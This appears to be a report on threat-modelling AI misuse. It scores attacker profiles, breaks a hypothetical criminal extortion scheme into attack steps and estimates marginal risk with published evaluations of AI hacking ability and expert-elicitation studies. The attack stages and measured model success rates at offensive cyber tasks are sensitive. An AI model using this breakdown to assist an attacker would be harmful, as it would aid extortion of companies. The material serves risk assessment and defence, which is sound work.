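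The researcher has graduate training in microbiology, works alone in a shared university laboratory and has pursued the plan for several months with little money. Zhang scores this person [S2, P3, C1, I2, F1, T4]. The model would add little by explaining biology the researcher already knows. It might help more with planning and logistics, so Zhang suggests testing how much it helps experts with those tasks.

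Most of the scores fit the description, but S2 doesn't. Zhang writes that the researcher has minimal experience of AI beyond basic consumer interfaces, which is S1 in the table. S2 requires someone to run their own copy of a model. The error is only one tier, but it matters because a developer can watch for suspicious requests to its chat assistant but can't see what someone does with a model on their own computer.

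The criminal group has five members under an informal leader and wants quick profits. It has commercially available hacking tools, rented infrastructure and moderate funds, but limited knowledge of its targets. Zhang scores it [S3, P2, C2, I3, F3, T2] and suggests testing whether a model speeds up research on targets and lowers the expertise an attack requires.

The I3 score contradicts Zhang's definition. An actor at I3 owns and operates its infrastructure, and Zhang excludes resources that a third party could take away. The group's servers are rented, so their owner can switch them off. If anyone with a credit card could rent the same servers, the group belongs in I1, where Zhang lists commercially available computing. I2 is for resources that the general public can't get.

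The score for the group's AI skills has a similar problem. Zhang describes the group's fluency with AI as "intermediate", the name of tier S2, but scores it S3, "advanced". The score for domain knowledge (P) is reasonable, but the explanation is confusing because P measures how much the group knows about hacking, while Zhang refers to its knowledge of particular targets.

### Agreement between raters

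Three of the twelve scores therefore conflict with the definitions or with the accompanying text, even though one person wrote all of them. People at different companies would probably disagree more often. Zhang assessed the taxonomy against a published list of quality criteria, such as conciseness and whether its tiers overlap, but didn't report having several people score the same actors independently.

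Small disagreements accumulate across six attributes. If two raters choose the same tier 80% of the time on each attribute, and their disagreements on different attributes are unrelated, they will produce identical profiles in only about 26% of cases (0.8⁶). At 90% agreement, the figure is still 53%. Most of their profiles would differ by just a tier or two, and many of those differences wouldn't matter, although the researcher's S2 shows that some would.

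Zhang compares the current state of threat profiles to ESG ratings, which score companies on environmental, social and governance issues. A 2022 study of six rating agencies found that the correlations between their scores ranged from only 0.38 to 0.71. It attributed 38% of the divergence to the agencies rating different attributes. A common list of attributes should fix that part of the problem, but agencies with identical lists would still have disagreed because the other 62% had other causes.

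Raters may disagree about some of the boundaries. A group of four could be C1 or C2 by size, so the rater has to decide whether it has a leader. Ten criminals with specialised jobs are C2 by size and C3 by structure. Rented equipment is hard to classify because Zhang separates what an actor already has from what it could buy, and renting has elements of both. Raters may also disagree more about states than about ordinary criminals. The experts RAND consulted agreed much more on which attacks were feasible at OC1 to OC3 than at OC4 and OC5.

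Zhang wants an outside body to audit developers' profiles and file them in a public registry before test results are known. The auditor would check that a policy addresses all six attributes and that the tests match the profile. This would expose the gaps in today's policies, but the auditor could easily miss a wrong tier. As an easy extra check, two people could score each actor separately from the same written description and discuss every difference. The developer should keep the description next to the scores and follow the description when they conflict. On RAND's scale, the full definition of a level similarly overrides its title.

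### Motive, willingness and numbers

All six attributes measure capacity. Zhang chose this deliberately, defining a profile as a description of an actor's structure without reference to identity or affiliation. As a result, readers can't use the scores to tell a dangerous person from a harmless one. With S corrected to S1, the radicalised researcher's profile would also fit many microbiology students who are short of money and have six months left on a project. Zhang's written descriptions do mention motives, but someone given only the scores wouldn't know them.

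NIST asks developers to consider the motivation, willingness, capacity and number of malicious actors when they estimate risk, under Practice 1.3. The number of actors belongs in that estimate because having ten thousand extortion groups instead of ten greatly increases the expected harm but doesn't change the tasks each group must complete.

Motive has to come earlier because it determines the tasks. Five people who want to sell a company's secrets to a rival would never contact the victim, while five with the same skills and money who want to embarrass the company would publish everything at once. A developer that recorded only capacity wouldn't know which of these pathways to study.

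Willingness could go in either place. It covers the risks an actor will accept and the harm it is prepared to do. The evidence for it is usually poor, but an assumption is still worth writing down, because a group that would never meet a stranger in person can't recruit an accomplice that way, however much money it has.

Zhang's table also has no row for protection from the law. RAND counts legal cover among the state resources available at OC4, and some criminals may have a weaker form of it if the local police leave them alone. Such protection would make it much easier for the extortion group to collect the money without getting caught. A sentence about where the group operates would cover this without adding a seventh attribute to the table.

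### Choosing a few profiles from 12,500

Five attributes have five tiers and one has four, so there are 5⁵ × 4 = 12,500 combinations. No developer could test for more than a handful. Many combinations are implausible, such as an institution of more than a hundred people with less than $1,000, and many others would lead to the same tests and safeguards.

For each harm, the developer needs at least one actor who could do serious damage with a little help and another who could do very little without help. Considering only the most capable actor is enough for some safeguards. If an expert team with plenty of money can't get past a filter, a beginner with the same access probably can't either. But it isn't enough for assessing marginal risk, because a capable actor may need the model least. A syndicate that already breaks into companies every week would gain little from a model that explains how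 to do it, while a beginner could gain a great deal.

A developer can start with an actor that NIST or security teams already recognise, write down its motive, score it, and then move one attribute at a time up or down a tier. This produces at most twelve variants, and the developer keeps only those that would change a test or safeguard. Moving the extortion group from $40,000 to $60,000 takes it from F2 to F3 but probably changes nothing. Giving it an accomplice inside the victim company moves it from I1 to I2, where Zhang lists insider positions, and calls for different safeguards.

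Changing one attribute at a time will miss actors who differ in several ways at once. The developer should therefore repeat the exercise from two or three quite different starting points.

### The criminal group's profile

The group in the extortion example now needs fixed values so that all tests and risk estimates refer to the same people. These values are assumptions chosen to fit the earlier description of a handful of people with some experience of fraud, no specialist hackers and a small budget.

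| Attribute | Value | Description |
|---|---|---|
| Motive | – | Money; the group drops a company that seems unlikely to pay |
| Willingness | – | Will threaten people and publish private data; avoids violence and meeting strangers |
| Technical sophistication | S1 | Uses chat assistants and coding tools through their ordinary interfaces |
| Prior domain knowledge | P2 | Understands the basic ideas of hacking and can follow instructions, but is often stuck when something goes wrong |
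| Organisational capacity | C2 | Five people with an informal leader |
| Operational infrastructure | I1 | Laptops, rented servers and software that anyone can get |
| Financial capacity | F2 | About $10,000 for each company it targets |
| Time horizon | T3 | Up to a month for each company, from choosing it to collecting the money |
| Number of such groups | – | Unknown at this stage |

This group is the same size as Zhang's criminal group and knows as much about hacking, but it has less money, less skill with AI and more time. It falls between OC1 and OC2 on RAND's scale. Its budget and time match OC2, but OC2 describes a person who is broadly capable in security, and four extra people with a background in fraud don't make up for the lack of that skill.

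Changing one attribute at a time gives two variants worth keeping. In one, the group pays an employee of the victim company for access, which raises I1 to I2. In the other, a member learns to run an open-weight model on a rented machine, which raises S1 to S2. A developer considering an open-weight release should treat the S2 variant as its main case.

The last two actors differ more from the others in the set. A beginner who works alone and knows nothing about hacking, [S1, P1, C1, I1, F1, T3], represents people who might attempt extortion only because a model coached them through it. A syndicate of ten experienced criminals with their own infrastructure, [S3, P4, C3, I3, F3, T4], is close to RAND's OC3. It can already complete all five tasks, so the main concern is how many more companies it could extort with the model's help.

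## Breaking a misuse pathway into steps

Once a developer has chosen a harm and described an actor, it has a scenario, such as five people with a background in fraud stealing a company's files and demanding money. To see where a model would help, the developer has to break the scenario into an ordered list of tasks.

One way to break a misuse pathway into steps is to start with the harm and ask what must already have happened. For example, when a criminal group tries to extort a company, the company pays only if it believes the group has its files. The group has the files only if it reached the computers that hold them. Before that, it had to get into the network, and to get in it had to know something about the company. In chronological order, the five steps are reconnaissance, initial access, movement inside the network, data theft and extortion payment. Each step should end in something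 an observer could check, such as "the group controls one employee's account". A step called "prepare the attack" has no clear end, so two testers could disagree about whether a model had helped anyone complete it.

The new list differs a little from the developer's first guesses. Finding files and copying them are now separate steps, because a group can get into a network and never find anything valuable. Threatening the company and collecting the money are now one step. This assumes that the group can already write convincing threats with a free model, so collecting the money is the part likely to stop it.

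A list of steps also makes test results easier to interpret. *ABC-Bench* (2026), a set of biosecurity tests for AI agents, aims to match tasks to the individual steps of a pathway, so that the results together indicate whether a model could complete all of it. Without this match, a low overall score can be falsely reassuring. Ackerman, Behlendorf and colleagues (2025) explain in *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models* that a model might fail 75% of the questions in a test, while the 25% it gets right add up to fairly complete instructions for one dangerous task.

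### Kill chains and ATT&CK

For cyberattacks, developers can begin with chains that defenders have already drawn up. Lockheed Martin's Cyber Kill Chain has seven stages:

1. *Reconnaissance*: the attacker studies the target.
2. *Weaponization*: the attacker prepares the harmful file or program.
3. *Delivery*: the attacker gets it to the victim, for example by email.
4. *Exploitation*: the attacker uses a weakness to make it run.
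5. *Installation*: the attacker gains a lasting foothold.
6. *Command and control*: the attacker sets up a channel for directing the program from outside.
7. *Actions on objectives*: the attacker does whatever the attack was for.

Defenders use the chain to decide where to intervene, since breaking any one stage can stop the attack.

MITRE ATT&CK is a more detailed matrix of tactics, which are an attacker's goals, and techniques, which are methods of reaching them. "Initial Access" is a tactic, and emailing a chosen employee a harmful attachment is one technique for it. MITRE compiles the entries from real attacks. NIST suggests that developers use such resources, along with published advisories on particular groups, to find steps at which a model could help attackers more than existing tools do.

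The Kill Chain divides the break-in in the extortion example into several stages, but it has no stage for moving from one computer to the next, and it puts both copying the files and collecting the money under "actions on objectives". That suits a defender, who wants to stop the attack long before anyone asks for money, but a developer also needs to know whether the group would get paid.

Both frameworks are also based on past attacks, as Zhang points out. Attackers avoid methods that take too long for what they earn, so few such methods appear in the record. Reading every email in a company's archive to find the most embarrassing ones is possible without AI, but few criminals would bother. A developer can't tell from the record whether a missing method is impossible or merely tedious, and a model could make the tedious ones practical. *ABC-Bench* therefore bases its threat models on both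 past attempts and the abilities that new technology might bring. A developer can similarly take its first draft from a catalogue, then ask at every step what attackers would do if skilled labour cost almost nothing.

### When a chain should become a tree

A simple chain is enough if there is only one realistic way to complete each step, or if all the ways are hard for the same reason. Otherwise the developer needs a tree, in which a step branches into alternative routes. For example, the extortion group could get initial access by tricking an employee into revealing a password, exploiting a flaw in the company's software, buying access from criminals, or paying an insider. The first route takes persuasion, the second technical skill, the third money, and the fourth an employee willing to help.

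The actor has to complete every step but needs only one route through each. Suppose exploiting a flaw would cost the group $30,000 in hired help, while buying access would cost $4,000 (both numbers are invented). The step then costs $4,000, because the group can take the cheaper route. A model that cut the cost of exploiting the flaw to $8,000 would make no difference, because buying access would still be cheaper. A model that cut it to $1,000 would save the group $3,000, even though it made that route $29,000 cheaper.

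The developer can estimate the cost of the whole pathway by adding up the cheapest option at each step, as long as the choice at one step doesn't affect the others. Often, though, one choice changes what the other steps require. An insider might cost more than a stolen password but already have access to the files, so the group wouldn't have to move through the network. In such cases the developer should compare the costs of complete routes.

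Ackerman and colleagues tried to describe a "biothreat chain" for attacks with bacteria, but found so many loops and alternatives that they called the result a schema instead. For one part of the process, the schema lists seven alternative routes, including one where the actor already has what it needs. They also label each task as essential or preferred, and record whether it applies to every attack or only to some routes. These labels would be useful for extortion too. Getting into the network is essential, but studying the company's accounts to decide how much to demand is only preferred, so a model that does the accounts well doesn't remove an obstacle that would have stopped the group.

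Some work spans every stage of the chain, such as operational security (avoiding detection) in the bacterial schema. The extortion group likewise has to stay anonymous from its first search to the final payment, and a mistake during reconnaissance could lead the police to it months later. A developer can record this work beside the chain instead of assigning it to one step.

### How fine the steps should be

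OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) divides the creation of a biological threat into five stages, from ideation to release. OpenAI and the biosecurity consultancy Gryphon Scientific wrote long-form questions covering all five. OpenAI's no-refusal versions of gpt-oss and the rival models it tested all seemed able to bring together relevant information at every stage. This result is worrying, but it shows little about where an attacker using one of these models would still get stuck.

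Ackerman and colleagues went much further, working with ten biosecurity specialists to define nine categories, such as acquisition and production, which they divided into 27 elements and then 117 tasks. Seven specialists and eight people with little or no technical background in biology then wrote 2,991 questions that an attacker might ask while trying to complete the tasks. The team included non-specialists because beginners ask different questions from experts. It then removed questions that were unclear, duplicated, easy to answer without AI or about terrorism in general, leaving 1,361. Each remaining question is linked to a task, an element and a category, so an evaluator can see which part of the process a model helps with.

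Many of the tasks in the breakdown take place outside the laboratory. Acquisition and production account for 44 of the 117 tasks, and even these include finding staff and premises. Another 22 concern the decision to use a biological weapon and the choice of target. The team asked its specialists to leave out tasks common to many kinds of terrorism, which makes sense for a biological test because it avoids counting one general ability many times. But a threat profile should include them, because failing at an ordinary task can stop an attacker as effectively as failing at a scientific one.

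Detailed steps go out of date quickly, so the specialists looked for tasks that would remain necessary for at least five years. A detailed list might also serve as a blueprint for attackers, so the team restricted the ordered list of 117 tasks to vetted users. NIST suggests that developers consider sharing specific steps in a chemical or biological attack with only a limited group.

A reasonable rule is to split a step if its parts are hard for different reasons, if different people do them, or if a model would help with one part much more than the other. The developer can stop when another split wouldn't change a test or safeguard. For the extortion group, five steps are probably enough at first, although initial access will need its branches.

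### Technical, operational and motivational barriers

For each step, the developer next has to say what makes it hard. NIST's appendix on chemical and biological misuse distinguishes three kinds of barrier:

- *Technical* barriers are gaps in scientific skill, including the know-how that people acquire only through practice and the ability to work out why an experiment failed.
- *Operational* barriers are practical: premises, equipment, materials, money, time, staff, and suppliers who screen their customers.
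- *Motivational* barriers keep people from trying. They may never have thought of such an attack, expect it to be too difficult, fear being identified or feel bound by moral norms.

NIST expects models to help more readily with technical barriers than with operational ones. A model can explain a procedure but can't supply a laboratory, though it might help an attacker work out the minimum equipment they would need. An attacker who gets past only the technical barriers may therefore gain little.

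Developers can easily overlook motivational barriers because tests of a model's knowledge don't measure them. According to NIST, a model could make a complex process look manageable and reduce the need for collaborators. Ackerman and colleagues argue that access to a model may make people more confident of success and so more likely to try, which is why their schema includes the decision to attack. Even bad advice could have this effect, although many of the extra attempts would then fail.

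NIST wrote these categories for weapons, but they also work for extortion. The group's trouble getting into networks is technical, moving the money is operational, and fear of prison is motivational.

### Measuring which stages are expensive

In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) propose a way to quantify barriers. They argue that the main cyber risk from advanced AI is that it could sharply reduce the time, money or skill needed for the most demanding stages of an attack. They therefore identify those stages first and then test whether a model makes them easy.

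The team analysed more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in real cyberattacks, along with records of other incidents, and chose seven typical kinds of attack. These include phishing (sending deceptive messages), malware and attacks on previously unknown software flaws. The evidence includes Google's record of how known "advanced persistent threat" groups used its Gemini models. Such groups are usually skilled and state-backed, so the sample may be less informative about small-time criminals.

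To find the expensive stages, ten of Google's offensive security experts estimated the effort needed to repeat thirteen high-impact attacks from 2010 onwards. They assumed that a Google security expert of median skill would do the work without AI. The team converted the estimates from working days to dollars at $500,000 a year and counted a stage as a bottleneck if it made up at least 10% of the total cost.

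| Stage | Attacks in which it was a bottleneck (of 13) | Average share of resources | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaponization | 9 | 35.9% | $206,700 |
| Reconnaissance | 7 | 19.2% | $44,800 |
| Actions on objectives | 5 | 17.6% | $525,000 |
| Exploitation | 4 | 9.8% | $19,300 |
| Delivery | 4 | 8.3% | $15,800 |
| Command and control | 3 | 6.4% | $17,300 |
| Installation | 2 | 3.2% | $8,300 |

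Preparing the attack tools and studying the target are the most frequent bottlenecks. The $525,000 average for actions on objectives comes almost entirely from the SolarWinds espionage campaign of 2020, and without it the average falls to $16,500. The 10% cut-off for a bottleneck is low. An equal share across seven stages would be about 14%, so a stage can count as a bottleneck while costing less than average. The thirteen attacks have 34 bottlenecks, or nearly three each.

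Most of the thirteen are also very different from small-scale extortion. They include Stuxnet, which sabotaged Iranian nuclear equipment, and NotPetya, which caused damage around the world. Four were large data breaches, which resemble the extortion example more closely. Their costs were spread more evenly over the stages.

Rodriguez and colleagues then tested an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash on 50 unpublished challenges that required the skills behind the bottlenecks. It solved 11: both trivial challenges, 4 of 8 easy ones, 4 of 28 of medium difficulty and 1 of 12 hard ones. Its success rate was 40% on avoiding detection and identification, 30% on developing malware, 11% on gathering information and 6% on exploiting vulnerabilities. The team concluded that the model couldn't give attackers breakthrough abilities and that AI at the time mainly added speed and scale. They also found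 that existing tests concentrated on exploiting vulnerabilities and neglected skills such as evading detection, at which the model did much better.

These scores are from early 2025 and don't show how current models such as OpenAI's Astra would perform. The method should stay useful longer than the results, but it still lacks a good way to estimate costs from the scores, because a model that solves 30% of malware challenges doesn't make malware 30% cheaper.

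### Different actors, different bottlenecks

The work a stage takes is also an imperfect guide to whether it will stop a particular actor. A median Google security expert can complete every stage given enough time, so for them a bottleneck is a stage that takes a lot of work. The extortion group might fail at a stage that the expert would finish in an afternoon.

A model that is good only at getting into company networks would remove the extortion group's main obstacle, but it would do little for the experienced syndicate or for the variant that pays an employee for access. A beginner working alone would get into the network but then probably get stuck at the next step.

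A model that is good only at sorting through stolen files would have almost the opposite effect. The syndicate could process more victims, but the five fraudsters would rarely have any stolen files to sort. Ackerman and colleagues similarly argue that information about biological weapons that greatly helps a small terrorist cell may be worthless to a state programme with its own scientists. The developer should therefore fill in the "relevance" column of a profile separately for each actor, even when the steps are identical.

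The table below does this for the extortion group, which has about $10,000 and a month for each company. The entries are assumptions to be checked against reports of real extortion cases and, later, test results.

| Step | The step is complete when | Main barrier for this group | Model's relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Reconnaissance | The group has chosen a company and knows who works there and which systems it uses | Operational, low: several days of dull work | Some: saves time but seldom decides whether the group succeeds |
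| 2. Initial access | The group controls one account or computer in the network | Technical, high: the group can follow instructions but gets stuck when they don't work | Potentially high: could explain what went wrong and suggest what to do next |
| 3. Movement inside the network | The group can open the systems that hold valuable files | Technical, high: every network is different, and defenders may notice mistakes | Potentially high, but only if the model copes with unfamiliar systems |
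| 4. Data theft | The group has copies of files the company wants to keep private | Technical, medium: finding the right files and copying them unnoticed | Some: could search large collections quickly |
| 5. Extortion payment | The group has the money and nobody has identified it | Operational and motivational, high: the company may refuse, and payments can lead to arrest | Low: existing tools already write the messages, and the model can't make the money safe to spend |

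The relevance ratings draw partly on what attackers already do. Rodriguez and colleagues record people using AI to research a target's infrastructure and staff (step 1), improve fraudulent business emails (step 2) and find sensitive documents in large collections (step 4). These cases show that attackers find AI useful for such tasks, but not that they would have failed without it.

Step 2 is the group's bottleneck. If a model removed it, step 3 would probably become the new bottleneck, and better help with step 2 would add little until a model could also help with step 3. A developer that tests only the current bottleneck may miss this, so it should look at the next one too.

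The two steps also require different levels of reliability. NIST points out that in some situations a model can try many times, while in others it must be right almost every time. At step 2, the group can approach one company after another until something works, so even an unreliable model could be useful. At step 3, the group is inside a network that somebody may be watching, so one mistake could end the attempt.

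### Errors in the chain

The developer may have left out a route. As far as Ackerman and colleagues know, none of the people who worked on their schema had planned a biological attack, so they had to reason from past cases. They warn that real attackers may have stronger motives to look for unusual routes, and recommend combining such tests with red-teaming, in which people play the attacker.

Leaving out a route can make the developer overstate or understate the marginal risk. If the developer forgets that the group could buy access for a few thousand dollars, it will treat a model's help with step 2 as decisive and overstate the risk. It will understate the risk if it leaves out a route that only the new model makes practical. For example, five people can't hold long, convincing conversations with hundreds of employees at once, but a model might be able to.

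A model can also make a step unnecessary. Criminals study companies in advance because each attempt takes days, and they don't want to waste that time on a company that can't pay. If an attempt took a few minutes, the group could try thousands of companies and choose its victims from those it had entered. Step 1 would almost disappear, and safeguards that rely on spotting people researching a target would lose almost all their value. A model could also remove the need to recruit a specialist. To check for this, the developer can delete each step in turn and ask whether an actor with the model could still cause the harm.

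Scoring the steps separately also misses a risk when the model works as an agent, using software tools and taking a series of actions by itself. Criminals often divide the work, with one person selling access, another stealing the files and a third negotiating. They have to find, trust and pay someone at each handover, and every extra person is someone the police might catch. An agent that carried out steps 2 to 4 by itself would remove the need for those extra people, even if it did no single step better than a person.

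Scoring steps separately can also make an agent look more capable than it is, because errors build up over a long task. Gemini 2.0 Flash often mistyped commands or got stuck repeating small variations of the same idea, which hurt it most in challenges with several stages. The developer should therefore add a row to the table for steps 2 to 4 as one continuous task. If a model can complete that task, the description of the actor may also need to change, since a scheme that used to take five people might take only one.

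## Estimating how much risk the model adds

The criminal group's table rates the model's relevance to each step with words such as "some" and "potentially high". A developer can use these ratings to decide what to test. It can't use them to estimate how much extra harm to expect, or to judge whether a model that makes the group more skilful is worse than one that only lets it attack more companies. To compare such effects, the developer has to combine them in one estimate.

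### The basic formula

For crimes that many people attempt every year, the usual formula multiplies four quantities:

*expected yearly harm = number of actors × attempts per actor per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × harm per success*

"Expected" means the average over many possible years, so the harm in any one year could be much higher or lower. The developer does the calculation twice, first for actors who have only today's tools and then for actors who also have the new model. The difference between the two results is the marginal risk.

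Of the three effects in NIST's cyber appendix, automation raises the number of attempts, attainment raises the chance of success, and accessibility raises the number of actors. The harm per success also rises if attackers can move on to richer victims. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), led by researchers at the AI risk management nonprofit SaferAI, uses the same four quantities to estimate the harm from nine kinds of cyberattack.

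### The criminal group in numbers

The figures in this example are invented. The second column gives the group's chance of completing each step without the new model, assuming it has completed the earlier steps.

| Step | Chance of completing it | Attempts that end here, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Reconnaissance | 0.9 | 100 |
| 2. Initial access | 0.5 | 450 |
| 3. Movement inside the network | 0.2 | 360 |
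| 4. Data theft | 0.6 | 36 |
| 5. Extortion payment | 0.8 | 11 |

The five chances multiply to 0.043, so about 43 attempts in 1,000 succeed.

Step 2 is still the bottleneck, because it ends more attempts than any other step. But step 3 has the lowest chance of success, which leaves the most room for improvement. If a model raised that chance from 0.2 to 0.6, the overall chance would triple to 0.130. Making step 2 certain would only double the original overall chance, and making step 1 certain would add just 11%. At any step, a model can multiply the overall chance by at most one divided by the step's original chance, which is five at step 3 and about 1.1 at step 1. A developer that looked only at where most attempts end would prioritize step 2 instead of step 3.

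Suppose there are 200 such groups, each makes two attempts a year, and each success causes $1 million of harm. Without the model, the expected harm is 200 × 2 × 0.0432 × $1 million, or about $17 million a year. With the improvement at step 3, it is about $52 million, so the model adds about $35 million a year.

If the model also attracted newcomers and doubled the number of groups to 400, the total would reach $104 million, six times the original. The better chance at step 3 would add $35 million alone and the extra groups would add $17 million alone, but together they would add $86 million because their effects multiply. Since there is no obvious way to divide that increase between them, Murray and colleagues use logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition. This attributes 61% of the increase to the improvement at step 3 and 39% to the extra groups.

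The doubling also assumes the newcomers are as capable as the existing groups, which is unlikely if they needed a model to get started. If only 2% of their attempts succeeded, they would add $8 million instead of $52 million. It is therefore better to calculate each profile separately and add up the results.

### Doubtful assumptions in the multiplication

Multiplying the chances of each step is correct only if each one assumes that the earlier steps succeeded. Murray and colleagues therefore ask their experts how likely an attacker is to complete a step after succeeding at the one before. A developer that takes its figures from separate sources will often miss this dependence between steps.

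For example, suppose half of all companies have weak security and half have strong security. The group's chances at steps 2 and 3 are 0.8 and 0.35 at the weak companies, and 0.2 and 0.05 at the strong ones. The averages are 0.5 and 0.2, the same as in the table, and they multiply to 0.10. But a group that gets past step 2 is probably inside a weak company, where step 3 is easier too. The chance of completing both steps is therefore 0.145, which raises the chance for the whole pathway from 0.043 to 0.063. Treating the steps as independent would understate the harm by almost a third.

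The model can also link success at different steps, because a model that can help with initial access can probably help with movement inside the network. Murray and colleagues partly account for this by tying their estimates for different steps to the same measure of the model's ability.

The figures in the table are also based on a single try at each step. If the group could make three independent tries at step 2, its chance of success there would rise from 0.5 to 0.875, and its overall chance from 0.043 to 0.076. In practice, whatever blocked the first try may also block the next two, and the group may not get a second try at step 3.

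This makes it important to define what counts as an attempt. Murray and colleagues distinguish a campaign, which may reach thousands of possible victims, from an attack on one of them. A developer that counted every deceptive email as an attempt but used the success rate for whole campaigns could overstate the harm a thousandfold.

Another simplification is that each attempt either succeeds completely or causes no harm. In the table, 11 of every 1,000 attempts fail only at the last step, after the group has stolen the files. If the company refuses to pay, its customers' private data could still end up online. In their example of ransomware, which locks victims' files until they pay, Murray and colleagues leave payment out of the chance of success and include it in the harm. They assume that 30% of victims pay an average of $550,000, which comes to $165,000 per successful attack, and add $650,000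 for recovery. About four-fifths of the harm therefore occurs whether or not the victim pays. The extortion example would be more accurate if it treated payment the same way.

Averages can also hide rare disasters. The average harm of $1 million per success might mean that 99 victims in 100 lose $500,000 and the other loses $50.5 million. With about 17 successes a year, roughly five years in six would pass without a $50.5 million loss, and anyone who checked the estimate against those years would think it was double the true figure. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that they don't model such extremes separately, and suggest that decision-makers may prefer to know the probability that harm exceeds a given amount.

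### Six parts of an argument about marginal risk

A developer still has to decide what evidence should go into the formula. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) lists six things that an analysis of misuse should cover. The framework was written for open-weight models, but developers of closed models can use it too.

| Part | What the analyst has to provide | Example for the criminal group |
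|---|---|---|
| 1. Threat identification | The kind of misuse, how it would happen, who would do it and with what resources | The profile and its five steps |
| 2. Existing risk | The harm that occurs without the model | Current extortion cases and losses |
| 3. Existing defences | Technical and legal measures that already limit the harm | Email filters, network monitoring, police action |
| 4. Evidence of marginal risk | What the model adds to existing tools, and whether existing defences can cope | Results showing that the model gets people past step 3 more often than older tools do |
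| 5. Ease of defending against new risks | How defenders could adapt, perhaps by using models themselves | Companies that use the same model to find their weaknesses first |
| 6. Uncertainty and assumptions | What the conclusion depends on | The number of groups; how quickly companies fix known flaws |

An accurate answer to a dangerous question doesn't count as evidence for the fourth part if the same information is on Wikipedia. If email filters catch deceptive messages whoever wrote them, a model's skill at writing them adds less risk than it seems to. The analyst can also choose other comparisons, such as comparing the publication of a model's parameters with offering the same model through the developer's own service. Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that the service would be safe, since people also get around the safeguards on closed models.

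Kapoor and colleagues used the framework to review seven earlier studies of misuse, on subjects from voice-cloning scams to biological weapons, and judged six of them incomplete. None of the six could show an increase in marginal risk by itself, though they stress that this doesn't make the studies wrong. The framework also explains some of the disagreement in the field, because researchers who covered different parts of it were often answering different questions.

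They then worked through two cases themselves. They judged the marginal risk of open-weight models to be considerable for fake sexual images of real people, because users could adapt a model to depict a particular person and had already caused documented harm. They judged it to be low for automated discovery of software vulnerabilities, because they knew of no case in which criminals had succeeded with an open-weight model, and because defenders could use the same tools.

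That second conclusion dates from February 2024 and is weak evidence about current models. However, Kapoor and colleagues also stated the assumptions behind it, including that defenders would keep their better access to the best tools and that better models wouldn't dramatically change the balance between attack and defence. Because they did, a reader in 2026 can check whether each assumption still holds.

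Most calculations with the formula omit the fifth part, defenders' reactions. Murray and colleagues leave it out because they think attackers will probably adopt AI faster than defenders. This omission may be reasonable for the first months after a release but is less so over several years.

### Plausibility, performance and observed use

*The PPOu Framework* (Goldstein and Sastry, 2024) ranks the evidence by how much it shows about the likelihood of misuse. PPOu stands for plausibility, performance and observed use.

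At the *plausibility* stage, the developer asks whether anyone could use the model to cause a given harm. A single success by a red team counts as evidence, and so does success at a similar but harmless task. Goldstein and Sastry suggest a safety margin, so that misuse may still count as plausible if the model narrowly fails but later improvements could close the gap. A failure is weaker evidence than a success, because a better prompt or an extra tool might have changed the result.

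At the *performance* stage, the developer asks how well the model does the job, including how reliable, cheap and easy to use it is. Evidence can come from standard tests, experiments with people, or comparisons with the tools an attacker already has. In one experiment that Goldstein and Sastry describe, researchers sent 7,132 US state legislators letters written by people or by an AI model. The legislators answered the AI letters only slightly less often, which suggests that someone could use a model to fake public opinion. In another case, students got chatbots to suggest pathogens that could cause a pandemic. This showed that misuse was plausible, but not how much risk the chatbots added, because nobody had compared them with an ordinary search engine.

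Evidence of *observed use* comes from the developer's monitoring, journalists' investigations and incident databases. It can show who misuses a model, for what and how often, and it sometimes completely contradicts what analysts predicted. In the 1980s, US government analysts worried that publishing encryption code would help the Soviet Union break into American networks. Instead, the problem turned out to be criminals using encryption to hide their crimes.

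Each stage informs a different part of the formula. If the developer finds that help with step 3 is plausible, it can no longer assume that the chance there stays at 0.2, and it needs performance tests to estimate the new figure. The cost of using the model affects how many attempts a group can afford. The number of groups is usually the weakest part of the estimate, because before release the developer can observe only the misuse of earlier models.

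### SaferAI's cyber risk models

Murray and colleagues chose their nine scenarios by combining types of attacker, target and attack. The scenarios range from an amateur sending false invoices to one state spying on another. The second, which is close to the extortion example, involves one to three people with about $10,000 who buy stolen passwords, copy an organisation's data and threaten to publish it.

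For every scenario, the team first estimated the harm attackers would cause with little or no help from AI. Its most detailed published example is about groups of about ten criminals who use ransomware against companies with 75 to 250 employees. The low and high values in the table are the 5th and 95th percentiles.

| Quantity | Low | Most likely | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups | 1 | 10 | 40 |
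| Attacks per group per year | 75 | 200 | 500 |
| Chance of success | – | 0.064 | – |
| Ransom per success, averaged over all victims | $50,000 | $165,000 | $400,000 |
| Recovery cost per success | $300,000 | $650,000 | $1.5 million |

Multiplying the most likely values gives about $102 million a year. As a check, the team calculated that each criminal would bring in about $210,000 a year before costs, which it found plausible. If everyone in the business earned about that much, total ransom payments would be roughly $600 million, compared with a published estimate of $813 million for 2024.

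Using the most likely values gives too low an average, though, because the ranges extend further above those values than below them. For quantities with no natural maximum, the team uses a distribution whose average is (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) ÷ 6. If 1 and 40 were the absolute limits on the number of groups, the average would be 13.5 instead of 10. The same calculation for the number of attacks gives 229 instead of 200, and together these two changes raise the expected harm by about 55%. The team therefore also runs Monte Carlo simulations, in which a computer repeatedly draws a value for every quantity from its range and multiplies the values. After thousands of rounds, the results show how likely different amounts of harm are.

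To estimate the effect of AI, the team used scores on two sets of hacking tests, Cybench and BountyBench. It asked cybersecurity experts how each quantity would change if attackers had a model that could solve a given task and all the easier ones. Nine of the 43 experts it approached took part. Each gave a best guess, a lowest and highest plausible value, and their confidence that the true value lay in that range. They then discussed their reasons and estimated again. This is a form of Delphi study, which collects expert judgement in rounds.

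Each scenario required about 50 estimates from each person, so the nine experts covered only the ransomware scenario. For the others, the team had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five imaginary experts, such as a malware analyst and a specialist in network defence. On the ransomware scenario, the simulated experts' probability estimates were within 6% of the human ones on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attacks, were up to 70% lower. When the estimates were multiplied together, the human experts' figure for the increase in total risk could be more than ten times the simulated experts' figure.

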